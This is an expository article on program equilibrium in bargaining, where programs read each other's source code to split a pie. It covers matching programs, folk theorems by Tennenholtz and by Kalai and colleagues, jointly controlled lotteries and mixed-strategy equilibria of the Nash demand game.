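# Bargaining between programs that read each other's code: which agreements can be equilibria

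## What does it mean to bargain through programs that read each other?

Two owners must split a pie of size 1. Instead of negotiating in person, each submits a computer program that reads the other program's full source code and then names a share for its owner. If the two shares add up to at most 1, each owner gets the share their program named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Game theorists have studied arrangements of this kind since the 1980s, and they call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. The open questions here are which divisions of the pie such a pair can sustain, and whether the programs' ability to read each other's code keeps the owners from ending up with nothing.

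*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which gave the concept its name, was motivated by software agents that act for their users on the internet, of which the automatic bidders on eBay were the best-known example. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) adds AI systems that negotiate for people, blockchain contracts that execute only if other contracts have certain terms, and countries that write climate bills whose force depends on the text of other countries' bills. In each case, a party commits in advance to make its conduct depend on the wording of what the other party has put forward.

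### The pie without programs

Economists describe a bargaining problem by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach together. If each owner's payoff is the size of its slice, the feasible set of the pie is all pairs (u₁, u₂) where neither number is negative and u₁ + u₂ is at most 1. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome helps one party without hurting the other. The efficient outcomes of the pie are the exact splits (x, 1 − x). The pair (0.4, 0.4) is inefficient because it wastes a fifth of the pie, which the owners could divide so that both gain.

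The Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, models this problem as a game. Owners 1 and 2 simultaneously demand x and y, which are numbers from 0 to 1. If x + y is at most 1, each owner gets their demand. Otherwise both get 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. In the demand game, every exact split is an equilibrium. Take the demands (0.7, 0.3). If owner 2 asks for 0.31 instead, the total comes to 1.01 and its payoff drops from 0.3 to 0. If it asks for 0.29, it gets 0.29. Owner 1 likewise loses by moving away from 0.7. The same argument applies to other exact splits, such as (0.5, 0.5), (0.99, 0.01) and (1, 0).

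The demands (1, 1) are also an equilibrium. They add up to 2, so both owners get nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because the only demand that fits with 1 is 0, which also yields 0. Demanding the whole pie is the only best reply to an opponent who demands 0, so we can't rule out this equilibrium on the ground that such a demand is foolish in itself.

No other pair of single demands is an equilibrium. If the demands add up to less than 1, either owner can gain by also asking for what is left. If they add up to more than 1 and one of them, say owner 2's demand y, is below 1, owner 1 does better by lowering its demand to 1 − y. So there is a line of efficient equilibria, over which the owners' interests are exactly opposed, plus one equilibrium in which both get nothing. The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't single out any of these.

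One more quantity matters for what programs can do, namely how much one owner can hurt the other. A player's minimax payoff is the least it can be held to when the other player tries to hurt it and it responds as well as it can. For owner 1 this is

v₁ = min over y of ( max over x of u₁(x, y) ).

If owner 2 demands y, owner 1's best reply is to demand 1 − y, which gives it a payoff of 1 − y. Owner 2 minimises that payoff by demanding y = 1, so owner 1's minimax payoff, v₁, is 0. Randomising over demands cannot push it lower, because no payoff in the game is below 0. By symmetry, v₂ = 0 too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call an outcome individually rational if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Since both minimax payoffs are 0, every outcome of the demand game is individually rational, however lopsided.

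The threat behind this floor is to punish the other owner by demanding the whole pie. An owner who carries it out gives up its own share, unless the other asks for nothing. If the owners bargained in person, one might announce the threat and then decide not to carry it out.

### Programs in place of demands

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game, the base game, chooses a program instead of an action. The program takes the other player's program as input and returns an action of the base game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent statement of the definitions. When the base game is the demand game, p₁(p₂) is the demand that owner 1's program makes after reading owner 2's, and p₂(p₁) is the demand that owner 2's program makes after reading owner 1's. The owners receive the demand game's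 payoffs for these two demands. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair (p₁, p₂) where neither owner can gain by changing only their own program.

The owners choose their programs at the same time, and neither ever sees the other's. Once both programs are submitted, the owners cannot change them. Each program then runs with the other's text as input, and the two resulting demands take effect together. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, the players submit simultaneously and independently, and Tennenholtz assumes that the outputs take effect in parallel, as in any game that people play once.

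If the owners submitted their programs in sequence, the first to submit would take nearly everything. Suppose that owner 2 could see owner 1's program before writing its own. Owner 1 could submit the single line "demand 0.99", and owner 2 could do no better than demand 0.01. With simultaneous submission, an owner can still submit "demand 0.99", but without knowing whether the other program will demand 0.01 or less.

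Submitting a program lets its owner commit conditionally. The program can make different demands against different opponents, and the owner cannot relent after submitting it. A threat to demand the whole pie, which might not be credible in ordinary bargaining, becomes binding when it is written into the program.

The simplest programs don't use the ability to read code. A constant program ignores its input and always makes the same demand. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise remains an equilibrium of the program game when constant programs replace the actions. Their definitions cover games with finitely many actions, such as dividing a pie in hundredths, with 101 possible demands. If owner 2 submits "demand 0.3", any program owner 1 submits will produce some demand x against a fixed 0.3, and no x gives owner 1 more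 than 0.7. Hence "demand 0.7" and "demand 0.3" form a program equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so do "demand 1" and "demand 1", which leave both owners with nothing. Reading code therefore removes none of these equilibria, including breakdown, and can help only by adding new ones.

The model must also deal with programs that never stop. Suppose a program runs the other program to find out what it will demand, then asks for the rest. If both owners submit this program, each copy keeps running the other and neither ever outputs a demand. Every author in this field has to handle such cases somehow. Tennenholtz restricts the players to a simple language without loops, in which every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all stop when they run on one another. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's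 Dilemma*, also allows assigning a default action to any program that fails to stop.

### The matching program

The best-known program in this literature does not try to predict anything. It compares two texts. For the pie it takes four lines:

```
IF the other program's text = this program's text THEN
    demand the agreed share
ELSE
    demand 1
```

Suppose both owners submit this program, with agreed shares of 0.7 for owner 1 and 0.3 for owner 2. The texts are identical, so each program demands its owner's agreed share, and each owner gets it. If owner 2 submits anything else, owner 1's program detects the difference and demands the whole pie. Owner 2 then gets at most 0 instead of 0.3, so it has no reason to switch. The same reasoning applies to owner 1, and to any other exact split written into the program.

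The matching program is much harsher than a constant one. An owner whose program always asks for 0.2 gets 0.2 against the constant program "demand 0.7", but gets nothing against the matching program, because the two programs' texts differ. The matching program's owner gets nothing either. This punishment holds a deviating player down to its minimax payoff, so Tennenholtz could use programs of this type to prove a counterpart of the folk theorem, a result about how wide a range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium in repeated games.

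Two identical programs can demand unequal shares if each knows which player it belongs to, as Tennenholtz allows. The shared text lists a share for player 1 and a share for player 2, and each copy looks up its own. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) describes another method, using two different programs that each recognise the other but would not recognise a copy of themselves.

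A second puzzle is how a program can contain its own text for comparison, since that text would have to contain itself, and so on without end. Howard solves this with quotation. His BASIC program has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a closing line. It reads the opponent's program line by line and checks it against the stored data twice, first as instructions and then as data. Only an exact copy passes both checks. Most later authors skip this construction and give each program access to its own source code. Oesterheld notes that this changes none of the results.

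Several people came up with the idea independently. The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard published it in 1988 and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press. Howard credits the underlying thought to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players who wear a complete numerical code of themselves on their foreheads. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it, which is fair to the published record but leaves McAfee out. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

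All of these authors studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, which poses a different problem from dividing the pie. In Howard's version, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, each defector scores 9 and each copy of MIRROR scores 13. Matching programs in this way gives the players of the Prisoner's Dilemma a good equilibrium, which they otherwise lack. The owners of the pie already have many good equilibria, and their difficulty is coordinating on one.

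### Three rules for choosing a split

One response to that difficulty is to choose an outcome by principle. A fair-division rule is a function that takes any bargaining problem, consisting of a feasible set and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), and picks one outcome from the feasible set. The three standard rules all use the parties' gains over disagreement, u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂.

The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950 and which is a different thing from the Nash equilibrium, picks the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the gains:

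(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

At that outcome, any small change that raises one party's gain by some percentage lowers the other's by at least the same percentage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, from 1975, looks at what each party could hope for. Let b₁ be the most that party 1 could get in any feasible agreement that leaves party 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define b₂ in the same way. The rule picks the efficient outcome at which

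(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂),

so that each party receives the same fraction of its best possible gain. The egalitarian rule compares the gains directly and picks the efficient outcome at which

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

On the plain pie, where payoffs are linear in the size of the slice and disagreement gives each owner 0, all three rules give each owner half. The Nash product is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. Each owner's best possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition reduces to x = 1 − x, which is also the egalitarian condition and holds only at x = 1/2.

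Small changes to the problem can make the rules choose different splits. If owner 2 has no use for more than 0.6 of the pie, the Nash and egalitarian rules still give each owner one half, since the cap excludes only splits that they would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now measures owner 2's gain against a best case of 0.6, so owner 1's share x satisfies x = (1 − x)/0.6, which gives owner 1 0.625 of the pie and owner 2 0.375. If there is no cap but each unit of pie is worth twice as much to owner 2 as to owner 1, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give each owner one half, while the egalitarian rule solves x = 2(1 − x) and gives owner 1 two thirds.

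The definition of program equilibrium includes none of these rules. Two matching programs that contain the split (0.9, 0.1) are as stable as two that contain (0.5, 0.5), and an owner who thinks the first split is unfair still gains nothing by submitting a different program.

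## Which splits can a pair of programs hold in place?

A pair of programs can hold any division of the pie in place, including divisions that waste part of it. This follows from Tennenholtz's theorem that, in finite games, the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. A payoff pair is feasible in this sense only if the players can reach it by choosing their actions independently, though each may randomise over its own. This restriction excludes no division when the owners can cut the pie wherever they like, but it excludes many payoff pairs when they can't divide the prize.

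### The theorem on the pie

Applied to the demand game, the theorem comes to this. Program equilibria yield every payoff pair (a, b) with

a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1,

and no other pair.

No two programs can produce a pair outside this triangle, whether or not they are in equilibrium, because the demand game never gives an owner less than 0 or both owners together more than the whole pie.

For the other half, let (a, b) be any point in the triangle, and suppose both owners submit the matching program, with a as owner 1's agreed share and b as owner 2's. Since a + b is at most 1, each owner gets its demand. If owner 2 submits any other text, owner 1's program demands 1, and owner 2 gets 0 whatever it asks for, so randomising doesn't help. Submitting a faulty program doesn't help either, because Tennenholtz gives the owner of a program that fails to produce an action a payoff below anything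 in the base game. Owner 2 therefore gets at most 0 by deviating, which is no more than b. The same argument applies to owner 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The pair (0.3, 0.3) wastes 0.4 of the pie, but it is just as stable as the exact split (0.7, 0.3). If owner 2's program always demanded 0.3, owner 1 could ask for 0.7 and get it. But owner 2's matching program demands everything when owner 1 submits a different text, which owner 1 would have to do to ask for 0.7. This clause protects each owner from a greedy opponent, but it also stops either of them from claiming the unused part.

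The matching program's punishment is harsher than necessary. Suppose it demanded z instead of 1 when facing a program that isn't its copy. If owner 2 deviated, their best demand would be 1 − z, so the agreement holds as long as 1 − z is no more than owner 2's agreed share, b. For (0.7, 0.3), z = 0.7 is enough, so owner 1's program can always demand 0.7. For (0.3, 0.3), z must be at least 0.7, so each program has to demand more than twice as much when facing a different program as when facing its copy.

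At the end point (1, 0), owner 2 gets 0 whether it keeps the agreement or breaks it. This is still an equilibrium, because equilibrium only requires that nobody gain by switching, but owner 2 has no reason to stay there. If it submits "demand 0.01", out of spite or by mistake, it loses nothing and owner 1 loses the whole pie. Under an agreement on (0.99, 0.01), owner 2 would lose 0.01 by making the same move. The folk theorem by Cooper and colleagues for programs that simulate one another covers only payoffs strictly above the minimax payoff, which excludes end points like this one.

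In the pie game, the harshest punishment is a single demand. In other games it may be a randomised action, and it may depend on which player deviated. Tennenholtz's general program therefore stores each player's agreed strategy and, for every pair of players, the strategy one uses to help hold the other to its minimax payoff. The program goes through the players in order, compares each player's program text with its own, and plays the stored punishment for the first player whose text differs. If one of three owners deviates, the other two programs both punish that owner.

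### Responding to the program and not to its demand

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats programs as one example of a commitment device, meaning anything a player can hand its choice to in advance, such as a sales agent, a lawyer, a newspaper advertisement or a contract.

A device space consists of a set D₁ of devices for player 1, a set D₂ of devices for player 2, and a function R that assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. R determines the response function of each device d₁ in D₁, which gives the action d₁ takes against each device player 2 might have chosen. The players choose their devices simultaneously and receive the payoffs of the actions that R assigns. A program game has the same form, where D₁ and D₂ contain the permitted programs and R runs each program on the other's text.

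The input to a response function is the other player's device. It may seem more natural to let a commitment respond to the other player's action, as people do when they promise to match whatever someone else does. Kalai and colleagues show what goes wrong with an example. Two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices they charge, the advertisements require

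p₁ = p₂ − 50 and p₂ = p₁ − 50.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p₁ = p₁ − 100, which no price satisfies. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the 2007 working version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, adds that retailers who tried to keep the promises by taking turns adjusting their prices would never finish.

Other promises fit too many outcomes to determine a division. Suppose each owner of the pie commits to demanding whatever the other's demand leaves over. If their demands are x and y, then x = 1 − y and y = 1 − x. These are the same equation, and every exact split satisfies it.

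Both problems disappear once commitments respond to devices. If each advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule that takes the competitor's posted price as its input, two retailers who post $500 with the rule "the competitor's posted price minus $50" both sell at $450. Each rule uses a number in the other advertisement that doesn't depend on what the other retailer ends up charging. The newspaper can refuse any advertisement that doesn't give a price against every permitted competitor. The matching program avoids circularity in the same way, because it compares texts that both owners fixed at submission, without computing what the other program will demand.

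Before this model, game theorists tried to avoid the circularity with hierarchies. Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR) built one in 1971. Players choose actions at the lowest level, and at each higher level they choose rules for responding to the rules one level down. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy's complexity may be why it has had few applications.

Another option is to keep commitments that respond to actions and settle the awkward cases by convention, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) does. Each player submits a function from the other's action to its own. A pair of actions takes effect if it is consistent with both functions and at least as good for both players as any other consistent pair. If there is no such pair, the players get the worst payoff in the game. On the pie, suppose owner 1 demands 0.7 if owner 2 demands 0.3,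 and 1 otherwise, while owner 2 demands 0.3 if owner 1 demands 0.7, and 1 otherwise. The pairs (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 1) are both consistent, and the first takes effect because it is better for both owners. The paper's folk theorem for two players supports every division of the pie in this way.

Their results depend partly on the convention, though. With four or more players, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium, because the players can choose their functions so that any single deviation leaves no consistent outcome and the deviator gets the worst payoff. Kalai and colleagues don't need the convention, because R always assigns a pair of actions.

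### The option of not committing

If each player had only one device, that pair would be an equilibrium whatever it did, since neither player could switch. To rule this out, Kalai and colleagues require the device space to be voluntary. For every action in the base game, each player must have a neutral device that takes that action whatever device it faces, and each of the other player's devices must respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices. A player can therefore stay out and choose any base-game action, and the other player's device can react only to the fact that the player has stayed out.

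Together, these requirements give every player at least its minimax payoff in equilibrium. Suppose player 2 has chosen its device, perhaps at random. That device responds identically to all of player 1's neutral devices, so player 1 faces the same distribution of player 2's actions whichever neutral device it picks. Player 1 can pick the neutral device that plays the best action against that distribution. By the definition of the minimax payoff, this gives it at least v₁.

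Kalai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a divorce that has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one, or appear in person and be either cooperative or aggressive. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, even a spouse who appears in person and intends to cooperate. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, so both spouses hiring one is an equilibrium, and their lawyers cooperate.

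An ordinary program game isn't voluntary in this strict sense, because "demand 0.3" and "demand 0.4" are different texts and a program may treat them differently. The matching program doesn't do this. It demands 1 against every non-matching program, whatever that program is about to demand. The whole triangle of divisions therefore remains available even if both owners are free not to commit.

### Where independent randomising falls short

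The commitment folk theorem covers every finite game with two players. For each such game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single voluntary device space whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff pair that the players could reach by randomising jointly. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the pairs that they could reach by randomising separately. On a finely divisible pie the two sets are the same, because the owners can reach every point of the triangle by simply demanding it. Kalai and colleagues show the difference with a game they call fight-or-relinquish:

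| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does and guarantees at least 2, so both minimax payoffs are 2. No single cell gives both players more than 2. If the players could agree to choose between the two cells worth 10 with a fair coin flip, each would expect 5.

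Programs that randomise independently can't do this. Suppose each program fights with probability p. Both fight with probability p², and player 1 fights alone with probability p(1 − p), so player 1 expects

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p².

This is largest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. Both players then fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time, so someone gets the prize of 10 less than half the time. Kalai and colleagues report the same figure as the best equal payoff that Tennenholtz's programs can reach in a slightly more complicated version of the game. The efficient equal payoff there is also 5 each, so they describe his equilibria as inefficient.

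Oddly, Tennenholtz's programs are more flexible than Kalai and colleagues' devices, since a program can output a probability distribution over actions and a device always outputs a definite action. The results differ because Tennenholtz considers only the case where each owner submits one program for certain, while Kalai and colleagues let the players randomise over which device to submit. Tennenholtz says in a footnote that he doesn't take the convex hull of the payoffs (the set of all their weighted averages), and that mixtures of programs may be a subject for further study.

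Without commitments, a shared coin would not get the players to (5, 5). Suppose a mediator tosses one and tells player 1 to relinquish and player 2 to fight. Player 1 would get 0 by obeying and 2 by fighting, so it would fight. In this game, players who only receive coordinated advice can't do better than (2, 2). To reach (5, 5), they need both a common random outcome and a penalty for ignoring it.

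Cooper and colleagues assume the common outcome, by defining a version of the program game in which all programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Two matching programs could then have player 1 fight if the first number is below 0.5 and player 2 fight otherwise. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* also reaches a folk theorem with jointly randomised payoffs by another route, in a model where players lose some of their payoff for the time their programs take to run. Kalai and colleagues need neither a shared source of random numbers nor a penalty for computing time, because their players generate the random number together.

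### A lottery that neither side can bias

Game theorists call this procedure a jointly controlled lottery. To choose between outcomes A and B with equal probability, the two parties proceed as follows:

1. Each party privately draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Call the numbers r₁ and r₂.
2. They submit the numbers simultaneously.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, so that 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 becomes 0.1. Call the result r.
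4. If r is below 0.5, A happens. Otherwise B happens.

Suppose that party 1 prefers A and submits 0.2, hoping that a low number will help. If r₂ is below 0.3, r lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and A happens. If r₂ is between 0.3 and 0.8, r lies between 0.5 and 1, and B happens. If r₂ is 0.8 or more, the sum is at least 1, r lies between 0 and 0.2, and A happens. The chance of A is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Any other number would give the same chance, because adding a constant and dropping the whole part only shifts the possible values around a circle.

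The lottery is therefore fair as long as one party draws honestly, whatever the other does. But if party 2 knew that party 1 always submitted 0.2, it could submit 0.4 and make B certain. Each party protects itself by drawing at random, and when both do, neither gains by choosing its number differently. This assumes that the parties can draw evenly. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) notes that game theory usually takes this for granted, and studies lotteries in which the players' coins are biased.

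Kalai and colleagues build the lottery into their devices. Each device contains a description x of the lottery the player proposes, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action s. If both devices contain the same x, they add their numbers, drop the whole part, and use the result to look up a pair of actions in x. If the proposals differ, each device plays its own fall-back action. A player who wants to stay out replaces x with a blank, and its device then plays s.

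In fight-or-relinquish, both players propose a lottery x with an equal chance of (fight, relinquish) and (relinquish, fight), draw r at random, and set the fall-back s to "fight". Changing r doesn't affect a player's chances. If a player changes x, the other player fights, and the player who changed x gets at most 2 instead of 5. Hence (5, 5) is an equilibrium payoff. By proposing other lotteries, the players can reach every point of the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2), which contains all the individually rational payoffs of this game.

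The fall-back action needs more care in games where the best punishment is random. In Kalai and colleagues' other example, players can fight in one of two styles, A or B. When both fight, one player, the copier, wins if the styles match, and the other, the trend setter, wins if they differ. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. To hold the trend setter to an average of 2, the copier must choose its style at random. Since devices output definite actions, the copier has to draw its style before submitting its device. If the trend setter's device could read the draw, it would choose the opposite style and get 3.

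The construction avoids this by offering no device that responds to the other's fall-back action. The ban on reacting to a neutral player's choice of action matters for the same reason. If a copier's device could read the style of a trend setter who had stayed out, it would hold the trend setter to 1, which is less than the trend setter's minimax payoff. Kalai and colleagues' device space is therefore deliberately more limited than a space of arbitrary programs, which can read anything in the other text. Tennenholtz's programs solve the problem by randomizing, since a program that outputs "each style with probability one half" reveals nothing useful to an opponent that reads it.

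If the parties can't submit simultaneously, whoever goes last controls the result. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum 1981) poses this problem for Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to decide by telephone who gets the car. Bob won't call heads if only Alice can see the coin. Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic version of the sealed number. Each player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the agreement depends on whether both players chose the same number of primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can practically work out how many prime factors the integer has, but the player who built it can prove the number later by revealing the factors.

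### A prize that the owners cannot cut

These lotteries matter most for a dispute over a single object, such as Blum's car. Such a dispute is the demand game with only two permitted demands, 0 and 1. An owner who demands 1 gets the object if the other demands 0. If both or neither demand 1, neither gets it. Both minimax payoffs are still 0.

Let the owners' programs demand the object with independent probabilities p and q. Their expected shares are u₁ = p(1 − q) and u₂ = q(1 − p), and for all values of p and q these satisfy

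√u₁ + √u₂ ≤ 1.

Equality holds when p + q = 1. The best equal result is therefore 1/4 each, and nobody gets the object half the time. If owner 1 expects 0.49, owner 2 can expect at most 0.09. By Tennenholtz's theorem, programs can hold in place every pair that satisfies this inequality, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). These pairs don't include (1/2, 1/2), where somebody always gets the object and each owner has an even chance of getting it.

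A matching program can do so if its owner adds one line that the comparison skips:

```
number = 0.2
IF the other program's text = this program's text,
   apart from the value in the first line, THEN
    r = (sum of the two numbers) without its whole part
    IF r < 0.5 THEN owner 1 demands 1, owner 2 demands 0
    ELSE owner 1 demands 0, owner 2 demands 1
ELSE
    demand 1
```

Each owner draws its number at random just before submitting. The first line must contain a plain number, because an owner could otherwise write a formula there that reads the other's number and always wins. If an owner changes anything else in the text, the other program demands 1 and that owner gets nothing. Each owner therefore expects half, and the object always goes to one of them. Replacing 0.5 with 0.7 gives expected shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If both programs also demand 0 for some range of r, the owners can reach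 the wasteful pairs too, so every point of the original triangle is again an equilibrium payoff.

A pie that the owners can divide only in hundredths lies between these cases. They can demand 0.70 and 0.30, but not 0.705 and 0.295. They can't get the second split on average by randomising independently either, because their demands would not always add up to exactly 1, and some of the pie would be wasted. An even joint lottery between (0.70, 0.30) and (0.71, 0.29) does achieve it. Half a hundredth hardly matters, but the gain from a joint lottery grows as the slices get coarser, and it is greatest for the indivisible object.

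Kalai and colleagues also discuss an indivisible item, with custody of a child as their example. In their version, each party values winning at 3, the other party winning at 2, and neither winning at 0. Each party signs a contract and encloses a sealed integer, 1 or 2. If the integers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields, and if they differ, the roles are reversed. A party that picks its integer at random expects 2.5 whatever the other encloses. If both instead insisted independently with probability one half, each would expect 1.25, because half the time neither would win.

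A finite set of devices cannot cover every lottery. With n equally likely numbers to draw from, the players can hold in place every individually rational lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, so n = 100 allows any whole percentage. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues show that a finite voluntary device space can cover all individually rational payoffs only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The expected shares of the indivisible object form a triangle, so covering them all takes infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues add that finite approximations are good enough for many practical purposes.

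### One round instead of many

These results are named after the folk theorem for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. As Kalai and colleagues state it, the equilibrium payoffs of patient players are exactly the individually rational payoffs in the convex hull of the single-round payoffs. The commitment folk theorem yields the same set. Tennenholtz's theorem can yield a smaller one because it does not take the convex hull.

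Both kinds of theorem rely on punishment. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek and colleagues describe the trigger strategy, the standard way to punish in repeated games. A player cooperates until the other deviates, then holds the deviator to its minimax payoff. This works only because the players meet again. The deviator keeps what it gained by deviating but loses in later rounds, and whether those losses outweigh the gain depends on how much the players care about the future.

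Suppose the owners split the pie repeatedly, and each round's payoff is worth δ times the payoff of the round before, with δ between 0 and 1. They have agreed on (0.3, 0.3) in every round, and both will demand 1 for ever if either breaks the agreement. An owner who keeps to it gets a stream worth 0.3/(1 − δ), while an owner who demands 0.7 gets 0.7 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if 0.3/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.7, which requires δ to be at least 4/7. Less patient owners will break it. Two matching programs can sustain (0.3, 0.3) in a single round, however impatient their owners are, because each program compares its own text with the other's before making its demand, so a deviator never gets the 0.7.

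When fight-or-relinquish is repeated, the players can take turns instead of using a lottery. They alternate between (fight, relinquish) and (relinquish, fight), and if either fights out of turn, both fight from then on. A player whose turn it is to relinquish gets 0, then 10, then 0, then 10, and so on, which is worth 10δ/(1 − δ²). Fighting instead gives 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). Taking turns is therefore stable if δ is at least 1/4. The discounted average per round is 10/(1 + δ) for the player who fights first and 10δ/(1 + δ) for the other, which is 8 and 2 when δ is 1/4, and about 5.26 and 4.74 when δ is 0.9. Both averages approach 5 as the players become more patient, but the first fighter's stays higher, whereas the lottery gives each player an expected payoff of exactly 5.

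The lottery's loser, however, ends the game with 0, although it could have secured 2 by fighting, and no later round makes up for the loss. The agreement is individually rational only at the time the players submit their devices, before either knows the result. In the repeated game, the player who relinquishes must be willing to do so each time its turn comes, and it is willing because its own turn to fight comes next. The one-round version has no later turn to offer the loser, and the agreement survives because the loser can no longer change its device.

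A player in a repeated game has to carry out the punishment itself, round after round, and in some games this leaves it worse off than forgiving the deviator would. When the players are dividing a pie, the threat is stable even without programs, because the demands (1, 1) are an equilibrium. A program carries out its punishment in either case, because its owner has no choice left to make once the two texts turn out to differ.

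## Do programs allow any split that ordinary bargaining does not?

Programs allow no new splits in the plain demand game. Owners who randomise over ordinary demands can already reach every payoff pair in the triangle that programs can sustain in equilibrium. Programs do allow new splits in games where theorists have an argument for one particular division. Those arguments assume that a player will abandon a threat that would hurt it to carry out, or will weigh a slightly larger demand against a slightly larger risk, and a binding program does neither.

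### Randomising over demands

The exact splits and the breakdown at (1, 1) are equilibria without randomising. To reach a wasteful pair (a, b), with a + b below 1, each owner randomises between a modest demand and a greedy one that takes everything the other owner's modest demand leaves. Owner 1 demands a or 1 − b, and owner 2 demands b or 1 − a.

Owner 1's modest demand fits with both of owner 2's demands, so it always brings in a. The greedy demand, 1 − b, fits only if owner 2 is modest. Let q be the probability of that. Owner 1 will randomise only if both demands are worth the same to it, which requires

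q(1 − b) = a, or q = a/(1 − b).

In the same way, owner 1 must be modest with probability p = b/(1 − a) to keep owner 2 willing to randomise.

For the pair (0.3, 0.4), the formulas give p = 0.4/0.7 = 4/7 and q = 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. Owner 1 demands 0.3 with probability 4/7 and 0.6 otherwise, and owner 2 demands 0.4 or 0.7 with equal probability. The table gives the probability of each outcome and what each owner receives.

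| | Owner 2 demands 0.4 | Owner 2 demands 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 demands 0.3 | 2/7: they get 0.3 and 0.4 | 2/7: they get 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Owner 1 demands 0.6 | 3/14: they get 0.6 and 0.4 | 3/14: both get 0 |

Owner 1 can't do better with any other demand. A demand x of 0.3 or less always fits and brings in x. A demand between 0.3 and 0.6 fits half the time and brings in x/2 on average, which is at most 0.3. A demand above 0.6 never fits. For owner 2, a demand y up to 0.4 brings in y, a demand between 0.4 and 0.7 brings in 4y/7 on average, which is at most 0.4, and a higher demand brings in nothing. The formulas also work on the edges of the triangle. For example, if a is 0, owner 2 always demands the whole pie and owner 1 demands 0 with probability b.

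In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen call equilibria with two demands each hawk–dove equilibria. They derive these for a version of the game in which owners whose demands fit within the pie divide all of it in proportion to those demands. For Nash's own payoffs, they construct a different equilibrium for any a below 1/2. Each owner demands a with probability a/(1 − a) and spreads the remaining probability over demands x between a and 1 − a, with density a/(1 − x)². Each owner's expected payoff is a.

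Both constructions pair every demand one owner might make with a demand by the other that brings the total to exactly 1. *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game* (Malueg, 2010) identifies this property, called balance, as the key condition for equilibria in which the players randomise. If owner 1 sometimes demanded 0.3 and owner 2 never demanded 0.7, owner 1 could ask for slightly more than 0.3 without any extra risk.

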